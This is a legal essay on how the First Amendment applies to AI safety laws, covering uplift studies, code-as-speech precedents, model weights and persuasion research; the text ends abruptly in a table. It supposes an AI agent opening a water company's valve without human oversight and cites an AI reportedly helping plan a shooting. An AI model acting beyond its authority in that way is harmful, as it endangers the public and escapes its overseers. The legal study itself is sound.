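The closest case to a weapons trigger was still open in late November 2026. Survivors and relatives of people killed in a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University are suing OpenAI. One widow says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack and that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI (Capriel, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, 2026). OpenAI argues in its motion that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information (Field, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, 2026). The plaintiffs amended their complaints, and OpenAI has asked the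 court to dismiss those too (Mathur-Ashton, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*, 2026).

If the judge reaches the First Amendment question, the ruling would concern damages after a person allegedly used something learned from a model to kill. A safety law imposes duties in advance, based on a prediction of harm, so the evidence for that prediction is important.

### What uplift measures

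That evidence mostly concerns uplift, which is how much better people perform a harmful task with a model than without it. A model can score highly on a biology exam and still provide no uplift if its users could have found the same answers online, or if they fail for reasons that text can't fix, such as poor laboratory technique. Researchers measure uplift by giving some people a model, giving similar people only ordinary resources, and comparing the results.

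In a laboratory study with harmless tasks, reported in February 2026, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work either with language models from mid-2025 or with the internet alone. On the main measure, 5.2% of the group with models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group. With about 76 people in each group, that is roughly four people against five.

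So few people finished that the main result would probably have missed all but a very large effect. A later analysis pooled the separate tasks and estimated that people with a model were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with a model somewhat reducing novices' chances of success or more than doubling them.

Tests done at a desk have produced much larger effects. In another study from early 2026, by Zhang and colleagues, novices answered difficult biology questions relevant to biosecurity, and those with models were roughly four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The two studies together suggest that the models were much better at supplying knowledge than at helping beginners complete practical work. Neither study measured anyone's ability to make a weapon. Developers have since replaced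 the models Hong's participants used with considerably stronger ones, so the laboratory result does not set an upper limit on how much current models could help.

A court would care about these numbers because tailoring is partly a question of fact. Atkinson and colleagues note that even under intermediate scrutiny, the government has to show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural" and that its rule will materially reduce them. The burden is heavier under strict scrutiny. If a model gives a would-be attacker nothing more than a search engine does, making it refuse questions hinders students and researchers without making anyone safer. A challenger would certainly cite Hong's main result. The state would cite the upper end of the interval and the desk-based study, and would argue that it cannot wait for an attack to prove the risk.

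Uncertainty about uplift is a serious problem for a state that wants to forbid a class of answers, because the state must justify the loss of those answers now. It is a much smaller problem for a state that requires developers to test for uplift and say what they will do if they find it, because uncertainty is a fairly good reason to require testing.

### How the government could win

The state's interest is as strong as any it could have. Even in the Pentagon Papers case, *New York Times v. United States* (1971), where the Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing classified documents, Justice Brennan accepted that the government may suppress some extremely dangerous facts. Salib's examples are nuclear secrets and the position of warships in wartime. Laws can also survive demanding judicial review, as when the Supreme Court upheld a ban on expert advice to terrorist groups in *Holder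 v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010).

The usual exception for dangerous speech would not help the state much. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the state may punish advocacy that is intended and likely to produce imminent lawless action. Salib thinks that would be very hard to show for AI output. A model's explanation of some chemistry may not advocate anything, and the attack, if it ever came, might be years away. The state would do better to argue that its law is narrowly tailored.

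The narrow scope of SB 53 helps in defending it. The statute counts only foreseeable risks of catastrophic harm, and the help a model gives must reach the level of an expert. A chatbot that discusses the history of chemical warfare or the symptoms of poisoning falls far short of that level. Salib's proposal to penalise answers about rat poison would be much harder to defend as narrow, and he acknowledges that a law narrow enough to survive the strictest tests will also provide less safety.

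A challenger would propose less restrictive alternatives, such as prosecuting people who try to build weapons or controlling the materials they need. The state can answer that punishment after a mass killing comes too late. Salib makes a similar point about lawsuits, which deter catastrophes poorly because no company could pay for the damage. Controls on materials are a better alternative, and the state would need to explain why they are not enough alone.

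The exclusion for information already public in "a substantially similar form" may be the state's most useful provision. It keeps the law away from most of what a library offers, and its test is nearly the same as that of an uplift study that gives its comparison group the internet. But "substantially similar" is hard to apply. A model might collect facts from forty published papers, put them in order and correct a beginner's misunderstandings, producing a lesson that was not public even though every fact in it was. If a court read the exclusion broadly, it would exempt much of what makes such a model dangerous. If the court read it narrowly, the law would cover arranging and explaining public facts, as textbooks do.

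The duty attached to the trigger may matter even more than its wording. Atkinson and colleagues think that model outputs are not speech, but they warn that if courts disagree, requiring a licence before release or barring models from telling users how to build a bomb could count as a prior restraint under the First Amendment. A prior restraint suppresses speech before it happens, and courts presume that it is unconstitutional. Requiring large developers to test their models and publish their safeguards is much less demanding, so it has a reasonable chance of surviving strict scrutiny. A state that wanted to keep a model off the market because of its chemistry answers would need considerably better evidence than four successes against five.

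## Why might a trigger about what an AI does escape free speech review?

A trigger based on weapons knowledge faces some level of First Amendment scrutiny as long as courts treat a model's answers as speech. A state that bases its trigger on unsupervised cyberattacks hopes to avoid that scrutiny, or at least to face a less strict form of it. Its best support comes from cases about computer programs, where judges had to decide how the First Amendment applies to text that also makes a machine work.

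The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, reassessed those cases in February 2026 in a dispute over files for printing guns. Blackman and Flores (2026), lawyers for the company that distributes the files, reprint the court's opinion in *Defense Distributed v. Davenport*, their petition to overturn it. They read the older cases very differently from the court.

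### Encryption: Bernstein and Junger

In the 1990s, anyone who wanted to send encryption software to almost any foreign country needed a government licence. When Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, asked to share an encryption program called Snuffle, the State Department refused permission for both the program's source code and the academic paper describing it (Rozenshtein, 2024, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*). Source code is the version of a program that people write and can read, and software called a compiler turns it into object code for the machine.

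A divided Ninth Circuit panel ruled for Bernstein in 1999. The majority relied on evidence that cryptographers used source code to state their hypotheses precisely and let colleagues check them. The government argued that it was restricting only the code's ability to become working encryption software. The majority answered that programmers also write source code for other people to analyse. Judge Nelson dissented, calling encryption source code "a building tool" whose ultimate purpose was to encrypt messages.

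The Ninth Circuit then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion, but the State Department settled with Bernstein before the rehearing. The opinion has no legal force, but courts still cite it, and its admirers summarized it in the slogan "code is speech". Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks the slogan overstates the fairly banal point that something can be code and still be speech.

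The Sixth Circuit's ruling went further and remains good law. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show how computers work, and the export rules treated posting as export. Officials let him export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code, but told him he would need a licence to export an electronic copy containing controlled software. A reader learns the same thing from either version, so the officials were evidently worried about what a computer could do with the electronic one.

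In *Junger v. Daley*, Martin (2000) held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers exchange ideas through it, rejecting the trial judge's view that the code's functional side overshadowed its expressive side. He compared source code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. On his approach, what the code can do matters only later, when a court asks whether the government had good enough reasons for its rule. For that question he pointed to intermediate scrutiny, and he accepted that national security can outweigh speech. Because the government had since changed its regulations, he sent the case back without deciding whether Junger could post his programs.

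The legal scholar Orin Kerr objected that Martin's reasoning would cover everything, because handing someone a padlock is the best way to explain how the padlock works, and robbing a bank is a very instructive way to teach bank robbery. Rozenshtein quotes this objection with approval, and the Third Circuit used the bank robbery example in its own opinion 26 years after *Junger*.

### Trading signals and DVDs

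In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Anthony Vartuli* (2000), the Second Circuit considered software whose output anyone could read. The company AVCO sold Recurrence, a program that gave customers instructions throughout the day to buy or sell futures contracts in Swiss francs and Japanese yen. Federal law required commodity trading advisors to register, and AVCO hadn't. Vartuli argued that Recurrence was protected speech and that the registration rule was therefore a prior restraint.

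The court accepted that registration would be a prior restraint if the program were protected speech, and it remarked that *Leaves of Grass* is protected on paper or on a screen. But AVCO promised customers that Recurrence left "NOTHING to interpret" and told them to follow its signals "with no second-guessing", rather than selling it as a newsletter or a learning program. The judges concluded that AVCO wanted its customer to be "an automaton", and that the program used language to induce action "without the intercession of the mind or the will of the recipient". The court held that the First Amendment did not protect words used that way, so it applied no scrutiny to the registration rule. One of the three judges declined to join the constitutional part of the opinion because he thought it unnecessary.

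The Second Circuit built on *Vartuli* a year later in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001). Eight film companies sued Eric Corley and his company, 2600 Enterprises, after Corley posted the source code and object code of a program that unlocked the encryption on DVDs. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans trafficking in such tools.

The judges reasoned that protection depends on whom a programmer is addressing. The First Amendment never protects a programmer's commands to a computer. It may or may not protect what a programmer conveys to an ordinary user, and a "momentary intercession of human action", such as the user starting the program, does not make the program's function speech. It protects what one programmer conveys to another, and the court applied this to object code as well as source code because a person can get information from either.

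Corley's posting was therefore speech, but the court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the ban. It reasoned that the law applied to his program only because of the program's "capacity to instruct a computer", which is not speech. FindLaw's summary of *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001) describes the ban as content-neutral, although a judge who read the statute as Justice Kennedy read Vermont's might have said that its subject matter was decryption.

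In *Green v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2022), the D.C. Circuit declined to block the same copyright statute. The court remarked that writing and communicating code "qualifies as First Amendment protected speech" and that every appeals court to address the issue had agreed. Blackman and Flores rely on that remark as proof of a consensus, but they acknowledge that nobody in *Green* disputed the point, so the court did not have to decide it.

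### Printable guns: Defense Distributed

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for making guns with a 3D printer, including a single-shot plastic pistol called the Liberator that has no serial number. In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general threatened legal action unless the company stopped publishing the files for state residents. In November the legislature made it a crime to give an unlicensed person in New Jersey digital instructions "that may be used to program a three-dimensional printer" to make a gun or a gun part. The company and the Second Amendment Foundation, whose members want the files, sued, arguing that all computer code is protected expression.

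Judge Krause, writing for the Third Circuit, agreed that the First Amendment can cover code but refused to assume that it does, because code is "inherently functional". People who claim protection must show that the particular use of code that the law burdens communicates ideas in a way that implicates the First Amendment. Code with "no expressive purpose, use, or intent" gets no coverage, so courts do not review restrictions on it under the First Amendment.

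Krause rejected Martin's comparison of code to a musical score. She reasoned that playing or composing music is always expressive, while code can make something entirely inexpressive happen. She compared purely functional code to a car engine, and added that laws against ransomware and computer viruses are not unconstitutional just because someone had to write the code.

The company also relied on *Sorrell*, but Krause dismissed that opinion's sentence on creating and disseminating information as dictum. In her view, Vermont lost because it discriminated against a viewpoint and meant to suppress certain marketing messages. Her reading is close to EPIC's and too narrow for the same reason. Still, within the Third Circuit, a developer can no longer win free speech coverage for code simply by calling it information.

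Krause found a closer comparison in *Winter*, the mushroom case that Tone uses to defend chatbots. The judges in *Winter* had contrasted the encyclopedia with aeronautical charts, which they described as technical tools, most like a compass. She relied on cases holding that the First Amendment does not cover such charts even though they convey information.

She told courts to decide coverage case by case, looking at:

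- the technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source code or object code;
- how the person who wrote it or uses it interacts with it;
- who is communicating with whom, or with what machine;
- whether its purpose is to perform a function, express an idea or both;
- what it communicates, if anything.

The Third Circuit upheld the dismissal because the complaint lacked detail and the company had declined the trial judge's invitation to add facts. The company listed file formats and asserted that the files expressed "technical, scientific, artistic, and political matter", but it did not explain which of them the statute covered or how anyone used them to convey ideas.

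The ruling gives a state defending a functional trigger less support than its language suggests. The Third Circuit held that challengers must plead facts that show expression. It did not find that any particular file was purely functional, so a better complaint about the same files might succeed.

### When does function count?

Martin treated source code as speech first and considered its function afterwards. Krause considers function first and may never reach the government's reasons. She said she was departing from *Junger*, and Blackman and Flores ask the Supreme Court to restore Martin's order of analysis. They argue that threats and incitement also do harm through their practical effects, yet courts treat them as speech and ask when the government may punish them. The analogy works well for a gun file that a hobbyist studies but less well for a command sent to a server, because a threat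 frightens only someone who understands it, while a server can carry out a command without anyone understanding it.

The order affects who has to prove what. Under *Junger*, the state must justify its rule with evidence of a real harm. Under *Defense Distributed*, the challenger must first explain how the code expresses something, and if the explanation is not detailed enough, the state wins without defending its law. Blackman and Flores complain that, for an unfamiliar technology, this demands expert-level detail before either side has gathered evidence. They also report that two weeks after the Third Circuit's ruling, a federal trial judge in Florida found it persuasive in *CTRLPew LLC v. Chiu* and refused temporary relief because the complaint lacked the facts needed to apply the five factors.

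The two courts might agree about more cases than the petition implies. Junger wrote his programs to teach, and the government accepted that scholars could use such code to convey ideas, so he would probably have passed Krause's test too. They would be more likely to disagree about code that somebody could learn from but nobody wrote or used for that purpose, which includes most of what an agent sends to its scaffold.

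The Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026), No. 26-184, shows that the petition was filed on August 10, 2026. New Jersey waived its right to respond, but the Court asked for a response on September 24, which suggests that at least one justice was interested. The state filed its brief opposing review on November 25. As of early December, the Court had neither granted nor denied the petition. The petition also raises a dispute over whether the case belonged in Texas or New Jersey, so the justices could take the case without addressing code.

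### A tool call under each rule

Suppose an agent with access to a water company's network outputs a line of text that opens a valve. The scaffold runs the line, and nobody reads it until an engineer checks the logs the next morning. None of the software cases involved an AI agent, but each of the rules below suggests a result. (*Green* adds no test of its own, since the parties agreed about coverage.)

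| Case | What the court asked about the code | Likely result for the valve command |
|---|---|---|
| *Bernstein* (withdrawn) | Do people in the field use it to express ideas to each other? | Not speech. An engineer could read the line, but nobody is using it to convey an idea. |
| *Junger* | Is it a means of exchanging ideas about programming? | Possibly speech, since a programmer could learn from it. The state must then pass intermediate scrutiny. |
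| *Vartuli* | Does it induce action without engaging anyone's mind or will? | Not speech. |
| *Corley* | Is it addressed to a computer, a user or another programmer? | Not speech, because it is addressed to a computer. |
| *Defense Distributed* | Does this use of it have an expressive purpose or intent? | Not covered, unless the challenger shows an expressive use. |

*Junger* is the least favourable of these cases for the state, but the state would still have a fairly good argument under it. Its interest in keeping the valve shut is unrelated to what someone might learn from the command, and Corley's free speech defence failed under the same test. The state would have to show that the danger is real, with evidence that models can do such things.

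The engineer who reads the log learns something from it, but the valve opened hours before she read it. If she publishes the log to warn other water companies, she is communicating with their engineers, and under *Corley* a law against publishing it would need a First Amendment justification. Her posting a line of text can therefore be protected even if a scaffold's execution of the same line is not.

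*Vartuli* looks like the closest match to an agent, since Recurrence also took in data and put out instructions that no person had drafted for the occasion. But Recurrence couldn't trade, so its customers read the word "buy" and made the trades themselves. That difference helps the state's argument about the valve, because if a court can deny protection to words that a person was supposed to obey, it can more easily deny it to a command that only software receives.

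Because the customer in *Vartuli* was human, the case could also be read too broadly. A state might argue that a chatbot guiding a novice through a weapons protocol step by step is just like Recurrence, so even branch (A) of SB 53 isn't about speech. I doubt that argument would work. The court relied on how AVCO marketed its product, and Blackman and Flores quote a passage in which the court distinguished software distributed "as speech", to convey information or opinions. Someone following a protocol with a chatbot's help asks questions, interprets the answers and decides whether to go on. If the test were whether the reader is supposed to follow instructions exactly, cookbooks could lose protection too.

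Some of AVCO's customers evidently second-guessed Recurrence, too. When the government produced evidence of how the system had performed, the defendants objected that the evidence came from users who had not followed it.

Agents sometimes ask a person to approve each step before the scaffold runs it, so a human is again involved, as the customer was in the software cases. An employee who reads and considers a command before rejecting it has used her judgment, but one who clicks "approve" two hundred times in an afternoon is much closer to AVCO's ideal customer. *Corley* suggests that such a click doesn't turn an operation into speech. Branch (B) of SB 53 draws a similar distinction, because it covers conduct without "meaningful" human oversight. How much attention counts as meaningful is a factual question, and the software cases offer little guidance on it.

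### The case for the line

The reasoning in *Vartuli* comes partly from the legal scholar Kent Greenawalt, who wrote that language "serves a variety of functions" and that the special reasons for protecting speech apply only to some of them. Philosophers have long observed that people can do things by speaking. Two people marry by saying "I do", and an officer gives an order by shouting "fire". The law already treats many such utterances as acts, including the agreements in restraint of trade that Kennedy mentioned in *Sorrell*.

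The Second Circuit listed the usual reasons for protecting speech, including the pursuit of truth, personal autonomy and the exposure of official abuse. All of them depend on someone thinking about what the words mean. They apply to a chatbot's explanation of how water systems fail, which a reader may doubt, repeat or use to criticise the water company, but it's hard to see how they apply to text that a model sends through a scaffold to control a valve.

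Krause quotes a different explanation from Robert Post, another legal scholar, who thinks navigation charts lack protection because they invite people to depend on them, whereas ordinary speech invites a response. This supports treating a tool call as unprotected, but it could equally apply to a chatbot whose users trust it completely. A state that relied on Post would therefore have trouble limiting its argument to AI actions.

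Rozenshtein argues that code counts as speech when people use it in a way analogous to traditional communication and its expressive function outweighs its functional role. He developed this test for model weights, but it can be extended to a model's outputs by separating output that people read from output that works as conduct. A person reads a chatbot's answer much as she would read a letter, but when a scaffold runs a command, the output is part of an act, even if it is in English. Rozenshtein admits that his test describes a spectrum with no clear dividing line, but an unread command that opens a valve is close to the functional end.

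### The case against it

One objection is that commands are language. A tool call usually looks more like source code than object code, and an engineer can often understand it at a glance. Blackman and Flores argue that programming languages are formal media for expressing ideas, citing computer scientists such as Donald Knuth, author of the paper *Literate Programming*. In their view, the same precision lets code both communicate and operate. A court that denies free speech coverage to code because it is functional would therefore deny it to code in general.

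That is a fair criticism of any rule that classifies a piece of text once and for all. It has less force against a test applied to a particular use, since a court can call the engineer's publication speech without saying the same about the scaffold's execution. But the criticism does show that much depends on how the judge describes the use. A developer might say that the agent's commands, taken together, record how it solved a problem, and that researchers study such records. If that were enough for free speech coverage, every command an agent runs would be covered. It shouldn't be enough where the law regulates running the commands and doesn't restrict the records.

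Tool calls that carry a message to someone are harder cases. When an agent sends an email or publishes an essay, the scaffold executes the call as mechanically as it would a call to open a valve, but the effect depends on people reading the result. Blackman and Flores cite Justice Barrett's observation in *Moody* that an algorithm may simply implement people's "inherently expressive choice". If a political campaign tells its agent to post leaflets online, a law against posting them restricts the campaign's speech, and it would be absurd to defend the law by saying that a tool call did the posting.

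So a legislature can't draw the line by the technical form of the output and has to ask whether the harm depends on someone reading it. Opening a valve does harm without a reader, while the extortion listed in SB 53's branch (B) usually requires someone to read the threat and believe it. Exploit code is even harder to classify, because a defender can learn about a flaw from the same lines that an attacker can use to break into a system. A legislature could also abuse any such test by relabelling speech as conduct, as Colorado tried to do in *Chiles*.

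### Are model weights speech?

A state may respond to a functional danger by restricting the release of a model's weights. A developer would argue that the weights are speech, whatever triggered the restriction. Paradis supports that argument, but Mark and Scher doubt it. A coalition led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla had already warned, in comments to a Commerce Department agency, that export controls on weights might "implicate the First Amendment", and cited the software cases.

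Rozenshtein replied in his article that anyone with a basic knowledge of Python can follow the source code for a small model, but even a skilled engineer can't read its weights, which are a list of numbers. A large model has billions of weights. To learn anything from them, people have to run the model or analyse it with sophisticated software. Weights mostly serve as part of the instructions for inference, the process of applying a model to an input.

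"Informational and Functional AI Capabilities" considers the objection that model weights are like raw scientific data. Like weights, a seismograph's output can't be read at a glance, yet the First Amendment may well protect it. The paper answers that people use seismograph readings to describe the world and use weights mainly to make a computer do something.

Rozenshtein allows two exceptions. If someone released weights as a protest against AI regulation, the government would have to meet a standard much like intermediate scrutiny. A restriction on weights might also violate users' rights if it stopped them from using a model at all, just as a ban on selling a video game would violate players' rights even though the game's object code is not protected. He thinks the second exception is narrow, because most people use models through a company's service and never need the weights.

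It may be wider than he suggests. Some people want to run a model on their own machine because they don't trust a company with their questions, or because they want to modify the model. If the state withholds the weights because it fears what people would learn from the model's answers, those users have much the same complaint as the readers in *Lamont*. Their complaint is weaker if the state fears that the model will break into networks, although they still lose its answers.

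The software cases also give developers more support than Rozenshtein acknowledges. He says that courts have wisely avoided repeating the *Bernstein* trial court's view that object code is protected expression. But according to the Third Circuit, the Second Circuit presumed in *Corley* that both source and object code are protected when one programmer conveys them to another. Weights posted for other researchers resemble object code in that experts with the right tools can extract information from them. *Junger* might also help, because having the weights is the best way to study a model. Martin used the same reasoning for source code, and Kerr jokingly applied it to a padlock.

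*Defense Distributed* leaves the matter open. The company had pleaded that its gun files "do not self-execute" and were "mere information stores", which also reasonably describes weights stored on a disk. Krause found these assertions insufficient, but she conceded that design files may not fit neatly into the categories of source code and object code, and weights fit them no better. A developer who learned from that case would describe in detail who downloads the weights, what those people learn from examining them, and how they share their findings. With those facts, a court might well hold that the First Amendment covers publishing weights to a research community, then apply intermediate scrutiny. The developer would have a much weaker claim if it were only copying weights from one of its data centres to another to run the model there.

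## Can a law turn speech into conduct by describing its effect?

A legislature that feared chemical weapons could write its trigger without mentioning information. The law could cover models capable of causing the production of a nerve agent, rather than models that explain how to make one. That sounds like a rule about actions, such as opening valves, but a chatbot that explains how to make the agent would still trigger it. Governments have made this kind of argument about human speakers, and the Supreme Court has rejected it.

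### Legal training for a terrorist group

The Humanitarian Law Project, a human rights organisation, wanted to teach members of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) how to settle disputes peacefully through international law and how to petition the United Nations. The PKK had fought a long insurgency against Turkey, and the US government had designated it a foreign terrorist organisation. Federal law makes it a crime to give such a group "material support", which includes training and expert advice as well as money, weapons and lodging. Some of the organisation's fellow plaintiffs wanted to help the Tamil Tigers of Sri Lanka. The plaintiffs challenged the law in court before anyone prosecuted them.

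In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court thought both sides had taken extreme positions. The plaintiffs claimed that Congress had banned pure political speech. The government asked for intermediate scrutiny, claiming that only conduct was at issue because the law generally stops people from handing over things like money and explosives.

Chief Justice Roberts, writing for six justices, pointed out that the plaintiffs could still say whatever they liked about the PKK independently. But he also held that the law regulated their speech based on its content, because whether they could speak to the PKK depended on what they said. Congress had defined training as teaching "a specific skill, as opposed to general knowledge", and expert advice as advice drawn from "scientific, technical or other specialized knowledge". Teaching the PKK to petition the UN was therefore a crime,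 but giving it a talk that conveyed only general knowledge was not.

Roberts relied on *Cohen v. California* (1971). California had convicted Paul Cohen of disturbing the peace for wearing a jacket with an obscene slogan about the draft. People usually commit that offense through acts such as brawling. Both laws could be described as directed at conduct, but as applied to these people, "the conduct triggering coverage under the statute consists of communicating a message".

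Branch (A) of SB 53 has a similar structure. "Expert-level assistance" with a weapon is close to "expert advice or assistance", and an evaluator can tell whether a model provides it only by judging the knowledge in its answers. The word "assistance" therefore doesn't turn those answers into conduct. The plaintiffs in *Humanitarian Law Project* asked whether a geography course would count as teaching a skill or as general knowledge, and Roberts declined to discuss it because nobody was proposing to teach one. AI developers can't avoid the question as easily, because a lesson in organic chemistry is general knowledge to most students but part of a specific skill to someone assembling a weapon.

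### Why the government still won

Roberts held that the government had met "a more demanding standard", which the Court has since described as strict scrutiny. He accepted a finding by Congress that terrorist groups are so tainted by crime that any contribution to them furthers their violence. Legal training could free up the PKK's other resources, lend it legitimacy, or help it use negotiations to gain time before new attacks. The training could also anger Turkey, a NATO ally.

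A State Department affidavit supported these conclusions, and Roberts gave it considerable weight. Justice Breyer, dissenting with two others, wanted specific evidence that these lessons would help anyone commit terrorism. Roberts replied that when the government is trying to prevent harm in national security and foreign affairs, it need not "conclusively link all the pieces in the puzzle".

A state defending a weapons trigger would quote that line, because the evidence on uplift is mixed and nobody can run the decisive experiment. It could add that SB 53 concerns help with the weapon itself, whereas Congress had banned lessons in peaceful negotiation. But Roberts was deferring to Congress and the executive on foreign affairs, where they know things that judges do not, and a state legislature has a weaker claim to that deference. A federal trigger backed by findings and a sworn account from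 the relevant agencies would be more likely to survive a challenge.

The other difficulty for a state is that a chatbot answers anyone who asks, and most people who ask about toxicology have no connection to a terrorist group. The federal law covered only speech made to designated terrorist groups, under their direction, or in coordination with them. Roberts wrote that the Court was not suggesting that a ban on independent speech would be constitutional, even if the speech helped terrorists.

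### Talk therapy as treatment

Colorado's ban on conversion therapy defined what counsellors could not do almost entirely by the intended result. It forbade "any practice or treatment" that attempts to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, which covered both electric shocks and conversation. Two lower courts agreed with the state that the law regulated professional conduct, and that the counsellor Kaley Chiles's words were simply her way of delivering a treatment.

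The U.S. Supreme Court reversed 8–1 on March 31, 2026. Justice Gorsuch wrote that Chiles's speech "does not become conduct just because the State may call it that". Colorado also argued that the law mostly regulated physical treatments and affected speech only incidentally. Gorsuch answered that a government could say the same about teaching or protesting, since both are activities. The question is whether the law regulates speech in the case at hand, even if it has many valid applications elsewhere. Chiles did not object to Colorado banning physical methods.

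Gorsuch then described two kinds of case in which a burden on speech is incidental. In the first, the law restricts speech only because it is integral to unlawful conduct, such as an offer to sell contraband. In the second, the law restricts expressive conduct for reasons unrelated to its message, as in *Sorrell*'s example of a ban on outdoor fires. Colorado's law fit neither category. The counselling was not integral to unlawful conduct, because Chiles's clients could lawfully try to change their own behaviour and a life coach without a licence could lawfully advise them on it. The state also allowed counsellors to affirm a young client's identity but not to help change it, so it was regulating the message. SCOTUSblog reported that the Court sent the case back to the lower courts for strict scrutiny and strongly hinted that the ban would fail.

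The fire example fits a law about agents that open valves without authority. A state defending a weapons trigger can't use that example, but it could argue that the speech is integral to unlawful conduct, since making a nerve agent, unlike anything Chiles's clients wanted to do, is a crime. In *Humanitarian Law Project*, the government compared the plaintiffs' speech to the words that make up a criminal conspiracy, but the Court didn't consider the comparison because the government hadn't developed it.

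The argument would be strong against a company that knowingly let its model coach someone building a weapon. It is weaker as a defence of SB 53, whose duties bind a developer before anyone has asked the model a question. Gorsuch looked for "a close causal connection" between the speech and a separate crime, and most conversations about dangerous chemistry lead to no crime.

Justice Kagan, writing only for herself and Justice Sotomayor, offered more help to such a law. She agreed with the result because Colorado had favoured one viewpoint, but she thought a law that was content-based and viewpoint-neutral would raise "a different and more difficult question". She reasoned that strict scrutiny is mainly meant to prevent officials from suppressing ideas, and that the Court has often relaxed it where that danger is remote. She was discussing doctors' and counsellors' offices, but a rule about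 nerve agents seems no more likely to be a disguised attempt to suppress opinions. Justice Jackson, the lone dissenter, would have allowed Colorado's law because it restricted speech only as part of regulating medical care, which doesn't obviously extend to software companies.

NetChoice, a trade association that often challenges internet regulation, responded to *Chiles* by declaring the "labeling game" over. NetChoice is right that a state cannot turn speech into conduct by relabeling it, but states can still regulate conduct carried out through language, because Gorsuch kept both kinds of incidental burden on speech.

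A few days before the decision, Lyons (2026) made a similar argument about chatbots in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*. Megan Garcia had framed her suit against Character Technologies as a complaint about faulty product design, but Lyons thinks the claim was content-based because the alleged harm came entirely from what the chatbot said. He compares it to *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), in which the Court protected people who picketed a military funeral with anti-gay messages from liability for emotional distress.

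Lyons is persuasive about the central claim, though perhaps not about every part of the suit. Garcia also complained that the app lacked safeguards for children. A court can decide whether a company should have checked its users' ages without judging any particular message, even if the messages caused the injury.

### Function as a substitute for subject

*Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015) is the main obstacle to arguing that "treatment" was a misleading label and that a law should fare better if it accurately describes what speech accomplishes. An Arizona town had different rules for different kinds of outdoor signs. Signs with ideological messages could be large and stay up indefinitely, while signs directing people to an event had to be small and come down soon after it ended. A church that held services in borrowed buildings and relied on such signs to tell people where to go challenged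 the rules and won. The Court said a law can be content-based on its face by naming a subject or, more subtly, by defining speech by its "function or purpose".

In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), the Supreme Court said that a law can be content-based because it defines the speech it regulates by function or purpose. Taken literally, that would make a law content-based whenever it applied to words because of what they are for. The Court narrowed the remark in *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022). Austin let businesses put digital signs on their own premises but did not let companies digitise billboards advertising something located elsewhere. The appeals court thought this distinction was content-based because an official had to read a sign to know which rule applied. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the official read the sign only to learn where the advertised thing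 was, and the sign's topic made no difference. Under this reasoning, defining speech by function or purpose is a problem when a legislature uses the definition as a proxy for subject matter and gets the same result. The Court sent the case back for intermediate scrutiny.

*City of Austin* helps answer one objection to functional triggers. An evaluator who tests whether an agent can break into a network will read the agent's commands, and a challenger could argue that a test requiring someone to read is a test of content. After *City of Austin*, the need to read is not enough to make a rule content-based. The evaluator reads the commands to learn whether they got through the firewall, just as the Austin official read a sign to learn an address.

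The decision does not help a trigger for models capable of causing the production of a nerve agent. A chatbot can cause that only by explaining the relevant chemistry to someone, so a trigger defined by this effect is in practice defined by the subject of the speech. Calling the capability "functional" would not protect the trigger either. In *Reed*, function meant what a sign was supposed to accomplish with the people who read it, whereas a functional capability does its harm without a reader. A statute that labeled both informational and functional capabilities "functional" would still regulate speech when it reached the informational ones.

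### Services to a prosecutor

In February 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14203, which imposed sanctions connected with the International Criminal Court. It barred Americans from providing services to or for the benefit of the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. Matthew Smith and Akila Radhakrishnan, two human rights advocates, wanted to send his office evidence and expert analysis about atrocities, and challenged the order in federal court in Maine. The government argued that the order was content-neutral and burdened their expression only incidentally.

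The ACLU's *Plaintiffs' Reply in Support of Their Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025) relies on *Humanitarian Law Project* and *Reed* to argue that the order restricted speech based on its function, since the advocates' reports would violate it only because their content would help the international court's prosecutor. The brief is advocacy, but it cites courts that had already accepted this reasoning. In 2021, a New York judge held that a similar order from Trump's first term was content-based because it restricted speech only if the speech benefited the prosecutor or deputy prosecutor. The Ninth Circuit had reached a similar conclusion in 2012 about services to designated terrorist groups.

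Smith and Radhakrishnan won a preliminary injunction in July 2025. Judge Nancy Torresen found that the order appeared to restrict substantially more speech than necessary, since it covered help with investigations unrelated to the United States or its allies. Her wording comes from intermediate scrutiny, so the government was losing even under the test it preferred. For the same reason, her ruling gives less support than the New York decision to the claim that banning speech based on its benefits calls for strict scrutiny.

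An AI law could have the same problem. Suppose a statute restricted any system that provides a material benefit to a hostile military. The statute would regulate operations when applied to an agent that transfers money or repairs a drone. But if it were applied to a chatbot that answers a foreign officer's questions about history, it would regulate speech because the speech was useful.

### Persuasion

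AI persuasion is a harder case, because researchers measure it by how people change afterwards. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), based largely at the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute, report four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about something neutral. The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, the best performers in a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared in advance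 and earned more if they did well.

| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
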